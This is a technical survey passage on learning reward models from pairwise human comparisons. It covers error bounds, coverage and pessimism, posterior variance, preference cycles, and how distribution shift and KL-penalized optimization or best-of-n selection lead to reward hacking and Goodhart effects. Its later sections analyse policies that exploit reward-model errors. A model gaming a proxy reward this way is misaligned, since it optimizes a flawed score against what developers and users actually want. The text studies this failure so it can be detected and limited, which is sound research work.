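The learning curves of the previous section assume squared error. For the logistic loss, theorists have instead bounded the error of the fitted weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear in a fixed embedding with m coordinates and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their bound uses the covariance of the difference vectors,

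V = (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

For maximum likelihood weights û and true weights u*, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖û − u*‖_{V+λI} ≤ C √( (m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² )

where C is a constant, B is the largest length allowed for the weight vector and λ is any positive number. The norm on the left is defined by ‖v‖²_V = vᵀVv. Applied to the weight error, this is the average squared error of the predicted reward gap on the training pairs. The bound says nothing about errors along directions that no training pair varies in, apart from the small term λI and the limit B.

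For a new pair with difference vector d′, the error in the reward gap is at most the right-hand side multiplied by

√( d′ᵀ(V + λI)⁻¹d′ )

This coverage factor is smaller the more often the training pairs differ in the same direction as the new pair.

The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. It is about 0.1 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, but about 1/22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. The bound multiplies n by γ², so the second case needs about five million times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Using the worst-case slope makes the bound far too pessimistic, because only comparisons with an almost certain outcome contain so little information about the size of the gap, and most real comparisons are not that lopsided.

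A developer may also not need the gap's exact size. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that how fast a model learns from a dataset depends on the margin between the compared responses and on how well the comparisons connect different responses. Margin matters because an estimation error changes the ranking of a pair only if it exceeds the true gap (*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, 2026). Connectivity matters, for example, when each response has its own embedding coordinate, so that nothing learned about one response transfers to another. If annotators then never compare responses from one group with responses from another, the data can't determine which group is better.

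### When the highest estimate is the wrong choice

Small error on the training pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one prompt and four possible responses. (A third embedding coordinate is zero for all four and is omitted here.) The true weights are (−1, 0.1). Of the dataset's n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C.

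| Response | Embedding | True reward | Coverage factor relative to C, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 31.6 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 31.6 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

D is the best response. There is a 0.27 probability that B beats C in their only comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood gives the first coordinate a positive weight, because no other comparison depends on that coordinate. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward then chooses A or B and loses about 1 unit of reward. More comparisons between A and B do not help, and the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

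A pessimistic estimate avoids this failure by replacing the fitted reward with the lowest reward consistent with the error bound. This is the fitted reward minus a penalty, which equals the coverage factor times the bound's right-hand side. The right-hand side shrinks like 1/√n. For A and B, the coverage factor grows like √n, so the penalty never shrinks. For D, the coverage factor stays near 1, so the penalty vanishes. The comparisons need to cover the direction in embedding space rather than the response itself. No annotator saw D, but it differs from C exactly as A differs from B, so the comparisons between A and B determine its reward relative to C.

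In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times the error bound times the coverage factor of the optimal policy's average embedding. It therefore doesn't matter if other policies have poor coverage. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems with a given coverage.

The coverage factors in the table are relative to C because comparisons don't determine an absolute reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses, at (1, 1) and (1, 0), compared only with each other. The uncertainty about the first response's score grows without limit as λ shrinks, because the comparisons give no information about the first coordinate. The uncertainty about the difference between the two scores remains bounded. Anyone who uses uncertainty as a warning signal should therefore compute it for the reward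 gap between a response and a reference response to the same prompt. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common embedding in the data as the reference.

Developers rarely compute a pessimistic reward, but they usually penalize KL divergence from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as a justification for such penalties. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a KL penalty, the plain reward estimate is enough, without pessimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty strength is β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the starting model's. It therefore can't put all its probability on one overestimated response the way the policy in the counterexample did. Given data that cover one good policy, about 1/ε comparisons are then enough to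 come within ε of the best value.

This result offers limited reassurance. The value that Wu and colleagues bound is the gold reward minus the KL penalty, and the allowed factor is very large when the penalty is weak, about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Their bound for a learner that collects comparisons as it learns, under a general preference model, contains the same factor, so it also weakens quickly as β falls.

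In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), Li, Yi and colleagues argue that high-dimensional embeddings rarely satisfy the coverage conditions behind these reward-estimation results, because limited prompts tend to produce embeddings near a low-dimensional surface. Their bound analyzes the policy directly and requires weaker coverage, but it assumes the true rewards are available, so it doesn't address errors in a reward learned from comparisons.

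### Counting how much comparisons can teach

The number of coordinates m is a crude measure of how much there is to learn. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, a few comparisons reveal most of the reward even when m is 4,096. Theorists therefore often replace m with the maximum information gain,

max ½ log det(I + K/λ)

where K is the table of pair-kernel similarities for n comparisons, λ acts as a noise variance and the maximum is over all possible choices of the n comparisons. In a GP with Gaussian noise, the expression inside the maximum is the amount of information that the observations give about the reward.

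With λ = 1, a first comparison with difference vector (1, 2) adds 0.90 to the gain. Repeating it would add only 0.30, but following it instead with a comparison whose difference vector is (1, −2) would add 0.75, because that comparison varies in a direction the first did not cover. The annotators' answers don't enter the formula, so a developer can compute the gain before paying for labels.

The maximum grows more slowly when the eigenvalues fall faster. For a linear kernel on m-dimensional inputs, it grows like m log n. For the squared exponential kernel, whose eigenvalues fall exponentially, it grows like a power of log n. For Matérn kernels, which suit rougher functions, it grows like n^(m/(2ν+m)), where ν measures smoothness. The pair kernel has the same growth rates as the original. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) extends this kind of result to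 comparisons between whole sequences of actions, again by bounding the gain in terms of the original kernel's gain.

Kayal and colleagues used information gain to show that learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from scores. In each round, their algorithm repeatedly requests a comparison of whichever pair has the most uncertain reward gap, then discards options that are unlikely to be the best. The algorithm needs roughly m/ε² comparisons for a linear kernel and 1/ε^(2+m/ν) for a Matérn kernel, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find an option that the true best beats with probability at most ½ + ε. These rates match those for learning from numerical scores. The algorithm also made better choices on average than an earlier method in a test on Yelp data, with 275 restaurants represented by 32-dimensional embeddings of their reviews.

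The algorithm avoids the tiny slope γ because after the first round it mostly compares close contenders. The logistic function is steepest, with a slope of ¼, when the reward gap is zero, so close comparisons are the most informative about the gap. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, prove a similar result for general classes of reward functions. In their bound, the main term depends on the slope when the best option is compared with itself, which is always ¼, and the worst-case slope affects only a term that grows more slowly with the number of comparisons. They conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. For kernel methods, information gain again bounds their complexity measure.

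Reward-model developers can't assume these rates apply to their models. Both algorithms choose their own comparisons and aim to find one excellent option, whereas most reward models learn from a fixed dataset and then score whatever a policy produces. A policy may also search in directions that the dataset's designers didn't think to cover.

### The posterior variance of a linear head

Coverage reappears in the GP's posterior variance, which we can derive in a few lines for a linear head. Start with a standard normal prior on the weights u, and suppose that annotators report the reward gap itself with Gaussian noise of variance s², so that yᵢ = u·dᵢ + noise. The negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

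½‖u‖² + (1/2s²) Σ(yᵢ − u·dᵢ)²

When we multiply out the squares, the labels yᵢ appear only in terms that are linear or constant in u. The quadratic terms, which set the width of the posterior, contain only the difference vectors. The posterior covariance of the weights is therefore

Q = (I + (1/s²) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ)⁻¹

and the variance of the reward gap on a new pair is d′ᵀQd′. With λ = s²/n, this is λ times the square of the coverage factor above, so the GP's standard deviation and the pessimistic penalty measure the same thing on different scales.

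As long as the developer fixes the noise variance and the kernel in advance, the labels have no effect on this uncertainty. Annotators could answer at random, and the posterior variance would be the same. (If the developer estimates s² from the data, inconsistent labels raise the estimate and hence the variance, but they raise it through a single number for the whole dataset.)

Real preference labels are binary, so the likelihood is logistic and the posterior is no longer Gaussian. A common approximation, the Laplace approximation, replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. For one comparison, the curvature of the logistic loss is

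p(1 − p) ddᵀ, with p = σ(u·d)

Zhu and colleagues derive the same expression in their proof. The curvature is the same for either label, so the labels affect the posterior covariance, (I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ)⁻¹, only through the fitted probabilities pᵢ. The weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for a comparison with even odds and about 0.05 for one that the model predicts with 95% confidence.

Reversing every label in the dataset changes the sign of the fitted weights and turns each p into 1 − p, which leaves p(1 − p) the same. The reward model then scores the worse response higher throughout, but its uncertainty is unchanged. The same holds for the exact posterior, because u and −u have the same prior distribution.

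Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this uncertainty to a whole network in *ActiveDPO*. For wide fully connected networks, they bound the error in the reward gap by a coverage factor that uses parameter gradients in place of embeddings. They then ask annotators about the pairs for which this factor is largest. Language models tend to have smaller gradients on longer texts, so the raw factor would favor pairs of short responses. Lin and colleagues correct for this by scaling all gradients to the same norm.

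### Errors that the variance detects and errors that it misses

Posterior variance responds to only one of three common reasons why a reward model scores a response wrongly:

- The training pairs hardly vary in some direction, so the data don't determine the reward there. The variance is high.
- The embedding has erased a distinction that matters, and two responses of different quality have the same embedding. Their difference vector is zero, so the predicted gap is zero and so is its variance.
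- Annotators consistently favor something that the developer doesn't want, and the training pairs cover it well. The variance is low, and falls further as the biased labels accumulate.

Length bias can arise in more than one of these ways. In the table below, the true reward depends only on correctness, with a weight of 1. The head has a standard normal prior and a logistic likelihood, with the Laplace approximation. In each of the first three rows, the tested response is one unit longer than the response it is compared with, and equally correct.

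| Training data | True gap | Learned gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs with difference (1, 1); annotators choose the response that is both longer and more correct 73 times | 0 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 100 pairs that differ only in length; annotators choose the longer response 50 times | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100 pairs that differ only in length; annotators choose the longer response 73 times | 0 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
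| Any pairs, with an embedding that omits correctness; the test pair differs only in correctness, by one unit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, length goes along with correctness. The annotators don't care about length, but you can't tell from the data which of the two they are rewarding, so the prior splits the credit equally. The large standard deviation reflects this ambiguity. A pessimistic score that subtracts one standard deviation would give padding a slightly negative value. A developer who looked for the most uncertain pairs would find ones that separate length from correctness, and labeling them would reduce both the error and the uncertainty.

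The third row has an error nearly twice as large and a standard deviation less than a third the size. Here the annotators do favor longer responses, and the reward model has learned their preference accurately. The standard deviation is almost the same as in the second row, where the annotators are indifferent to length and the learned gap is right. More comparisons by the same annotators would shrink the standard deviation but not the error. To detect the error, the developer needs a second source of judgments, such as experts or annotators told to ignore length.

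An embedding can also nearly erase a distinction. If a correct and an incorrect response have embeddings only 0.01 apart, the prior standard deviation of their reward gap is 0.01, so the GP predicts almost equal rewards with high confidence even when it has no relevant data. Its uncertainty about a direction therefore depends on how strongly the embedding represents that direction. Feature collapse in trained networks, where different inputs end up with nearly the same embedding, would make the variance least informative where the head has the least information.

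High variance doesn't prove there is an error either. The true reward may not depend on the uncovered direction, and then penalizing the variance makes the policy more cautious for no benefit. The optimization experiments test whether the penalty helps overall.

### Preferences that no single score fits

All of this assumes that some reward function explains the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when none does, Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data finds the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare. They also show that a reward does fit if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from a "good" and a "bad" distribution. That reward is the logarithm of the response's probability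 under the good distribution divided by its probability under the bad one.

Disagreement among annotators can make it impossible for a reward to fit their preferences perfectly. Suppose that a third of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third rank them 2, 3, 1 and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Each annotator is consistent, but as a group they prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with a probability of two thirds. To match these probabilities, a reward would need a gap of log 2 in each comparison. The gaps would then add up to 3 log 2 around the cycle, but for any reward they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison.

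Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this example to study how the embedding affects such conflicts. A reward model's excess loss is its loss above that of a perfect predictor of annotators' choices. They show that it is exactly the sum of an embedding loss and an agreement cost. Both terms use the average of the true choice probabilities over all responses with the same embedding. The embedding loss is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to these averages, and the agreement cost is the KL divergence from the averages to the reward model's predictions.

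A richer embedding separates more responses, so it lowers the embedding loss, or at least doesn't raise it. But it can also expose cycles that the averaging had hidden, which raises the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at least

2e + ½ℓ²P

where e is the mean squared difference between the true and averaged probabilities, P is a weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in the averaged preferences, and ℓ is the log-odds of the weakest preference that counts toward a cycle. The bound applies to rewards with predictions that stay within certain limits set by the averaged probabilities. In the three-response example with a fully detailed embedding, it gives 0.012, while the lowest possible excess loss is 0.038.

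They also measured both parts on synthetic preferences and on human ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, using pretrained sentence encoders for the human data. As the number of embedding dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They concluded that the best number depends on the dataset.

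The decomposition is sound, but it doesn't show that extra detail in an embedding is harmful in itself. A head that can compute any function of the embedding can ignore the added detail, so making an embedding finer never raises the lowest attainable loss. In the three-response example, an embedding that merges responses 1 and 3 moves the whole loss from agreement cost to embedding loss without changing the total. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from something else, such as the limits on the reward or imperfect fitting. Dong and colleagues' result about joint training concerns a particular feedback loop rather than ordinary training on a fixed dataset. They show that repeatedly retraining the embedding and reward while shifting the responses toward higher scores need not reduce either part of the loss, and that this process settles only when the reward is constant on the data.

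Posterior variance doesn't reveal cycles any better than it reveals biased labels. With enough comparisons among the three responses, the variance of every reward gap approaches zero, but the predicted probability stays at 50% when the true one is two thirds. Unlike a consistent bias, this misfit can be detected from the preference data, because repeated comparisons of the same pairs show that the predictions are wrong. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe kernels that can represent cycles by modeling the preference between two responses directly. Such a model no longer gives each response a score, which best-of-n selection and the usual reinforcement learning methods need.

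## Theory: error after the data shifts and after a policy optimizes the reward

The learning curves so far assume that a reward model scores the same kind of responses it was trained on. New prompts and a policy that moves toward high scores both break this assumption. Kernel theory has a seemingly exact formula for the error on new prompts. Error under a changing policy is harder to predict, because the responses the policy chooses depend on the reward model's own errors.

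### The overlap matrix

Under the training distribution, each eigenfunction φᵢ has an average square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Neither has to hold for other inputs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, collect the new averages in an overlap matrix:

Oᵢⱼ = average of φᵢ(z)φⱼ(z) over the test distribution

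If the two distributions match, O is the identity matrix. In the notation of the earlier learning curve, the expected squared error on noise-free test labels is

E_test = Σᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ + (E/n) Σᵢ OᵢᵢLᵢ², where mᵢ = (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the target's coefficient on φᵢ, and mᵢ is the part of vᵢ that the head fails to learn on average. Lᵢ is the learnability of φᵢ, n is the number of examples, and E is the error on the training distribution, including label noise.

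The first sum measures the unlearned part of the target on the new inputs. A diagonal entry Oᵢᵢ above 1 means that φᵢ takes larger values there, so any unlearned part of φᵢ adds more error. The off-diagonal entries let errors reinforce or cancel. If two eigenfunctions each have an unlearned part of 0.3, they contribute 0.18 to the error on the training distribution. On the new inputs, with the diagonal entries still at 1, they contribute 0.32 if their overlap is 0.8 and 0.04 if it is −0.8.

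The second sum measures how much heads trained on different samples differ. It gives most weight to eigenfunctions that the head has learned, so even a well-learned eigenfunction adds error on inputs where it takes large values. If the kernel can't express a pattern, its learnability is zero and its whole coefficient stays in the first sum, however much data there is.

A shift lowers the test error when it moves the test inputs to where the errors are small. For example, with a linear kernel, halving the length of every test embedding sets every Oᵢᵢ to ¼ and cuts the error to a quarter.

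Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s from the MNIST dataset. They kept the training distribution uniform and ran gradient descent on the formula's predicted error to find a beneficial test distribution, then gradient ascent to find a harmful one. Networks with 2,000 units per layer, and regression with the matching neural tangent kernel (NTK), both followed the predicted curves. Compared with testing on the training distribution, their error was lower on the beneficial distribution and higher on the harmful one. Images that were likely in one of these distributions were unlikely in the other. However, the researchers used the labels of all 1,000 images to find these distributions.

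The formula also bears on which comparisons to collect. In one of their linear examples, the target depended on 60 directions but mostly on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 training examples, inputs that varied only in those 40 directions gave a lower test error than inputs that varied in all 60. With more examples, inputs that varied in all 60 gave the lower error, because the target's dependence on the other 20 can't be learned from inputs that don't vary in them.

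Like the matched-distribution learning curve, the formula is an approximation for squared error. It can show which errors a shift amplifies in a reward model trained on comparisons, but it is unlikely to give exact numbers under a logistic loss.

### A policy chooses its own test distribution

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times exp(proxy reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called exponential tilting, and we can calculate its effect exactly when the embeddings are Gaussian.

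Suppose that embeddings h under the reference policy have mean zero and covariance C, the learned reward is u·h and the true reward is w·h. The logarithm of the tilted density is, up to a constant,

−½hᵀC⁻¹h + u·h/β = −½(h − Cu/β)ᵀC⁻¹(h − Cu/β) + constant

The optimized policy's embeddings are therefore Gaussian with the same covariance, and their mean moves from zero to Cu/β. The KL divergence between two Gaussians that differ only in their means is half the squared distance between the means, measured with C⁻¹. Here that is uᵀCu/(2β²). Let s_proxy and s_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and ρ their correlation. Solving for β then gives

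proxy gain = s_proxy √(2KL)

true gain = ρ s_true √(2KL)

Both rewards grow with the square root of the KL divergence. Estimation error lowers ρ, which makes the true reward rise more slowly. But in this model, more optimization always increases the true reward as long as ρ is positive.

The correlation ρ depends on the reference policy as well as the weights. In the earlier example, one comparison left the head with a weight of 0.5 on correctness and 1 on length. If correctness and length are independent with equal variance, ρ is 0.45 and the policy slowly becomes more correct. If longer responses tend to be less correct, with a correlation of −0.6, then ρ is −0.12 and optimization makes responses worse from the start.

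The overlap formula must be applied with care to an optimized policy's distribution, because the formula averages over training sets while holding the test distribution fixed, whereas a policy moves toward the errors of one particular reward model. Suppose that embeddings have 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, the true weights have length 1, and the errors in the learned weights also have length 1 and are perpendicular to the true weights. If the mean embedding moves by 3 standard deviations in a direction chosen before training, the average score is typically wrong by about 0.05. If it moves by the same amount in the direction of the learned weights, the average score is too high by 2.1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to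 be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

### A small missing term

To make the true reward turn down, the example needs something that the linear head can't represent. Let x be a single standard normal feature of responses under the reference policy. The proxy reward is x, and the true reward is

x − 0.2(x² − 1)/√2

For instance, x could be the level of detail, which helps readers up to a point. The terms x and (x² − 1)/√2 both have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the missing quadratic term accounts for 0.04/1.04, or under 4%, of the true reward's variance. Tilting by the proxy moves the mean of x from 0 to t, which produces a KL divergence of t²/2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The average true reward becomes t − 0.2t²/√2.

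| Shift t | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.60 |
| 3.54 | 6.25 | 3.54 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 1.46 | −0.90 |
| 7.07 | 25 | 7.07 | 0 | −0.98 |

True reward peaks after a shift of about 3.5 standard deviations and returns to its starting level at 7.1. Ordinary accuracy tests would not detect this decline, because the proxy ranks two responses wrongly only if their values of x add up to more than 7.07, which happens for about one in 3.5 million random pairs from the reference policy.

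After a shift of t, the overlap matrix's diagonal entry is 1 + t² for the linear eigenfunction and 1 + 2t² + t⁴/2 for the quadratic one. At t = 3, the shift multiplies mean squared error by 10 in the linear mode and by 59.5 in the quadratic mode, so the missing quadratic term's contribution grows from 0.04 to 2.38. The same shift would multiply a cubic mode's error by 271. Many common kernels give higher-degree patterns smaller eigenvalues, so a head learns these patterns last, and their errors also grow fastest under this kind of shift.

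The Gaussian-process uncertainty of a linear head understates the error in this example. After 10,000 scored examples with a noise variance of 1, the standard deviation of the predicted reward at t = 3.54 is 0.035, while the actual error in the average reward is 1.77. The posterior variance is calculated as if the true reward were linear in the embedding, which it isn't here.

Best-of-n selection reaches its highest true reward at roughly 3,000 samples in this example, but it would need around 200 billion to reach a KL divergence of 25 nats. Reinforcement learning can reach that divergence with much less computation. However, two methods can reach the same KL divergence and change the rewards by quite different amounts. Gao and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that a policy can change in ways that raise the KL divergence without affecting either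 the proxy or the true reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

The position of an error matters as much as its size. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) notes that tilted policies in general give exponentially more weight to errors at high proxy scores than to errors at low ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies over a handful of possible outputs, both with a largest overestimate of 0.9. One overrates rare, poor outputs, and tilting by it raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before stronger tilting lowers it to 0.40. The other overrates an output that is already common, so even an optimizer with a small budget can exploit the error.

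### Extrapolation by different kernels

How far a policy can push the score depends on how the kernel behaves far from the data. A stationary kernel, such as the squared exponential, depends only on the distance between two embeddings and falls to zero as that distance grows. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, so far from all of them it returns to the prior mean, usually zero, and the posterior variance returns to its prior value. Maximizing such a score therefore does not drive a policy far from the data, unless the responses near the data all score below the prior mean. But the score also does not reward real improvements far from the training examples.

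A linear head continues its trend forever. Doubling an embedding doubles the score, and also doubles its posterior standard deviation. NTKs of bias-free ReLU networks behave similarly along any ray from the origin. Canatar and colleagues note that these kernels have the form

k(z,z′) = ‖z‖‖z′‖ g(cosine of the angle between z and z′)

where g is a function that depends on the architecture. Doubling z therefore doubles its similarity to every training point and hence its score. The slope can differ between directions, so the function as a whole is not linear. If all training inputs have length R and all test inputs have length R′, the overlap matrix is (R′/R)² times the identity, and the error grows by the same factor.

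For a linear target, growth outside the training range is harmless once the head has the right weights. Nonlinear targets are harder. In a one-dimensional example with periodic features, Canatar and colleagues drew training inputs from a limited interval. The regression matched the target inside the interval with one example per feature but needed about 250 per feature to match it outside. On a narrow interval, some combinations of features barely vary, so their eigenvalues are close to zero.

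Most current language models normalize the final embedding, which fixes its length apart from learned scaling of the coordinates. The score of a linear head then can't exceed the length of the weight vector times the largest possible length of the embedding. This bound stops the score from growing without limit but doesn't prevent hacking. If embeddings with 4,096 coordinates and a length of 64 point in all directions equally, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1 but can reach 64. In the quadratic example, true reward was back at its starting level after a shift of only 7.

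### When is there a single hacking threshold?

Khalaf and colleagues study best-of-n selection and its variants. They replace each proxy score by its percentile u under the reference policy, a number between 0 and 1, and write r(u) for the true reward at that percentile. The best of n responses has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true reward is the integral of r(u)nuⁿ⁻¹. The hacking threshold is the value of n beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

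∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

For soft best-of-n, which picks among the n responses with probabilities proportional to exp(λu), the best λ is where the covariance of r(u) and u under the selected distribution is zero. (This λ is an inverse temperature, not a ridge penalty.)

They also state a theorem that true reward either changes monotonically with selection strength or has exactly one turning point. According to their corollary, the slopes of r at the two ends of the percentile range determine whether true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

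The theorem is too strong as stated. Take r(u) = 0.361u − 0.641u² + 0.333u³, which is bounded, never negative and slopes upward at both ends, so the corollary predicts steady improvement. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

0.361n/(n+1) − 0.641n/(n+2) + 0.333n/(n+3)

This is 0.0501 at n = 1, 0.0534 at n = 2 and 0.0502 at n = 10, then rises toward 0.053. The swings are small, but there are two turning points. The proof relies on a theorem about averaging a fixed function over a changing distribution, but the function in the proof also changes with n.

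The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if r(u) changes direction at most once. This is plausible for a proxy that tracks quality until the very top of its range, but less plausible for one with several flaws that appear at different scores. In the second case, a developer who stops at the first decline may miss a later improvement. A developer who sees steady improvement up to n = 100 also can't rule out a decline at n = 1,000.

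Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the threshold by solving these equations on a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores can come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every response. In the quadratic example, r(u) decreases only in the top 0.02% of proxy scores, so a random sample of 5,000 responses would contain about one response in that range.

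### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential. Such errors create a kind of hacking that a KL penalty can't stop. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as true reward plus error and consider a policy that changes the reference policy in only one way. It raises the probability of a proxy score above t from a tiny value P to c/t, where c is a constant. The average proxy score rises by about c or more, and the KL cost is about

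(c/t) log(c/(tP))

If P = 1/t³, a policy can raise the average by at least 1 through scores above 1,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from the reference policy, and the divergence needed approaches zero as t grows. With a normal distribution, log(1/P) grows like t²/2, so the divergence needed grows in proportion to t. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that other policies also have a high penalized reward, so training may not find the catastrophic ones.

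For light-tailed errors that are independent of an unbounded true reward, they prove the opposite, that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But independence is a strong condition, and an error can average zero at every level of true reward without meeting it. In their counterexample, true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except when true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the error has a variance of 4. Very high proxy scores then nearly always come from responses in that range with a large error. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0. It should be 1, because responses with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high score, but with either value true reward stops growing.

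The quadratic example fails for a similar reason. Its error is light-tailed but depends on the same feature as the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence probably explains the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models Kwa's group examined seemed light-tailed. When they sampled text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the Starling reward model's scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments use artificial heavy-tailed rewards.

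*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two cases. It models optimization as keeping only responses with a proxy score above a threshold m. If true reward and error are jointly Gaussian and true reward has the larger variance, true reward rises in proportion to m, whatever the correlation between reward and error. This agrees with the tilting result. Yet as m grows, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the remaining responses falls to zero, because their proxy scores are nearly the same. A weakening correlation among selected responses is therefore not by itself a sign of hacking.

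In their other case, the true reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true reward is small. The true reward then falls toward zero, its lowest possible value, at a rate of about 1/m^(b−1) for large m, where b > 2 sets how fast the error's tail falls. With b = 3 and a smallest error of 1, the true reward is about 0.14 at m = 10 and 0.0025 at m = 20. An independent heavy-tailed error would have returned it only to its baseline of 1. A lighter tail makes the collapse faster in this example, because a given error then requires an even smaller true reward. So predicting how bad the outcome will be requires knowing something about which responses have large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

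### What a developer would need to know in advance

A developer needs only the embeddings and the trained head, and no new labels, to compute the eigenfunctions and the direction in which tilting moves the policy, and to estimate the overlap matrix after a given shift. These show which patterns the shift will amplify. Whether amplifying them leads to reward hacking depends on how much the true reward differs from the learned one in those patterns, which the developer can measure only with judgments of true reward.

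Judgments on ordinary responses only partly predict where true reward will peak. If a developer obtains 1,000 true scores, with a noise variance of 1, for responses from the reference policy in the quadratic example, the estimate of the quadratic coefficient has a standard error of about 0.03. If the estimate equals the correct value of 0.2, a range of two standard errors either way puts the peak between 2.7 and 5.2 standard deviations, or between 3.6 and 13 nats. This forecast is useful, but it assumes there are no higher-order terms. If the true reward also had a cubic term, 0.03(x³ − 3x)/√6, it would never turn down, even though that term carries less than 0.1% of the variance and its coefficient is no larger than the standard error.

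Other results replace this knowledge with assumptions:

- *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the shortfall in true reward using the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors. The developer needs a limit on that angle, and a high correlation under the reference policy doesn't provide one, because it gives little weight to rare responses.
- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a KL budget from the number of comparisons n. If true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s_true and each response is relevant to a prompt with probability p, the gain is at most s_true √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pn)}). They recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pn).

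The logarithm in the bound by Aouad and colleagues comes from the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, which is at most √(2 log N). When every response has its own independent reward, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, so the best possible policy picks the best of at most about 2pn relevant responses. With p = 0.001 and n = 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 17%. This ceiling doesn't apply to a linear head if the reward really is linear, because a few comparisons then determine the rewards of responses that no annotator saw. The peak rewards in Aouad and colleagues' experiments with trained reward models nevertheless fit √(log n) well, although for the smallest model log n fits almost equally well.

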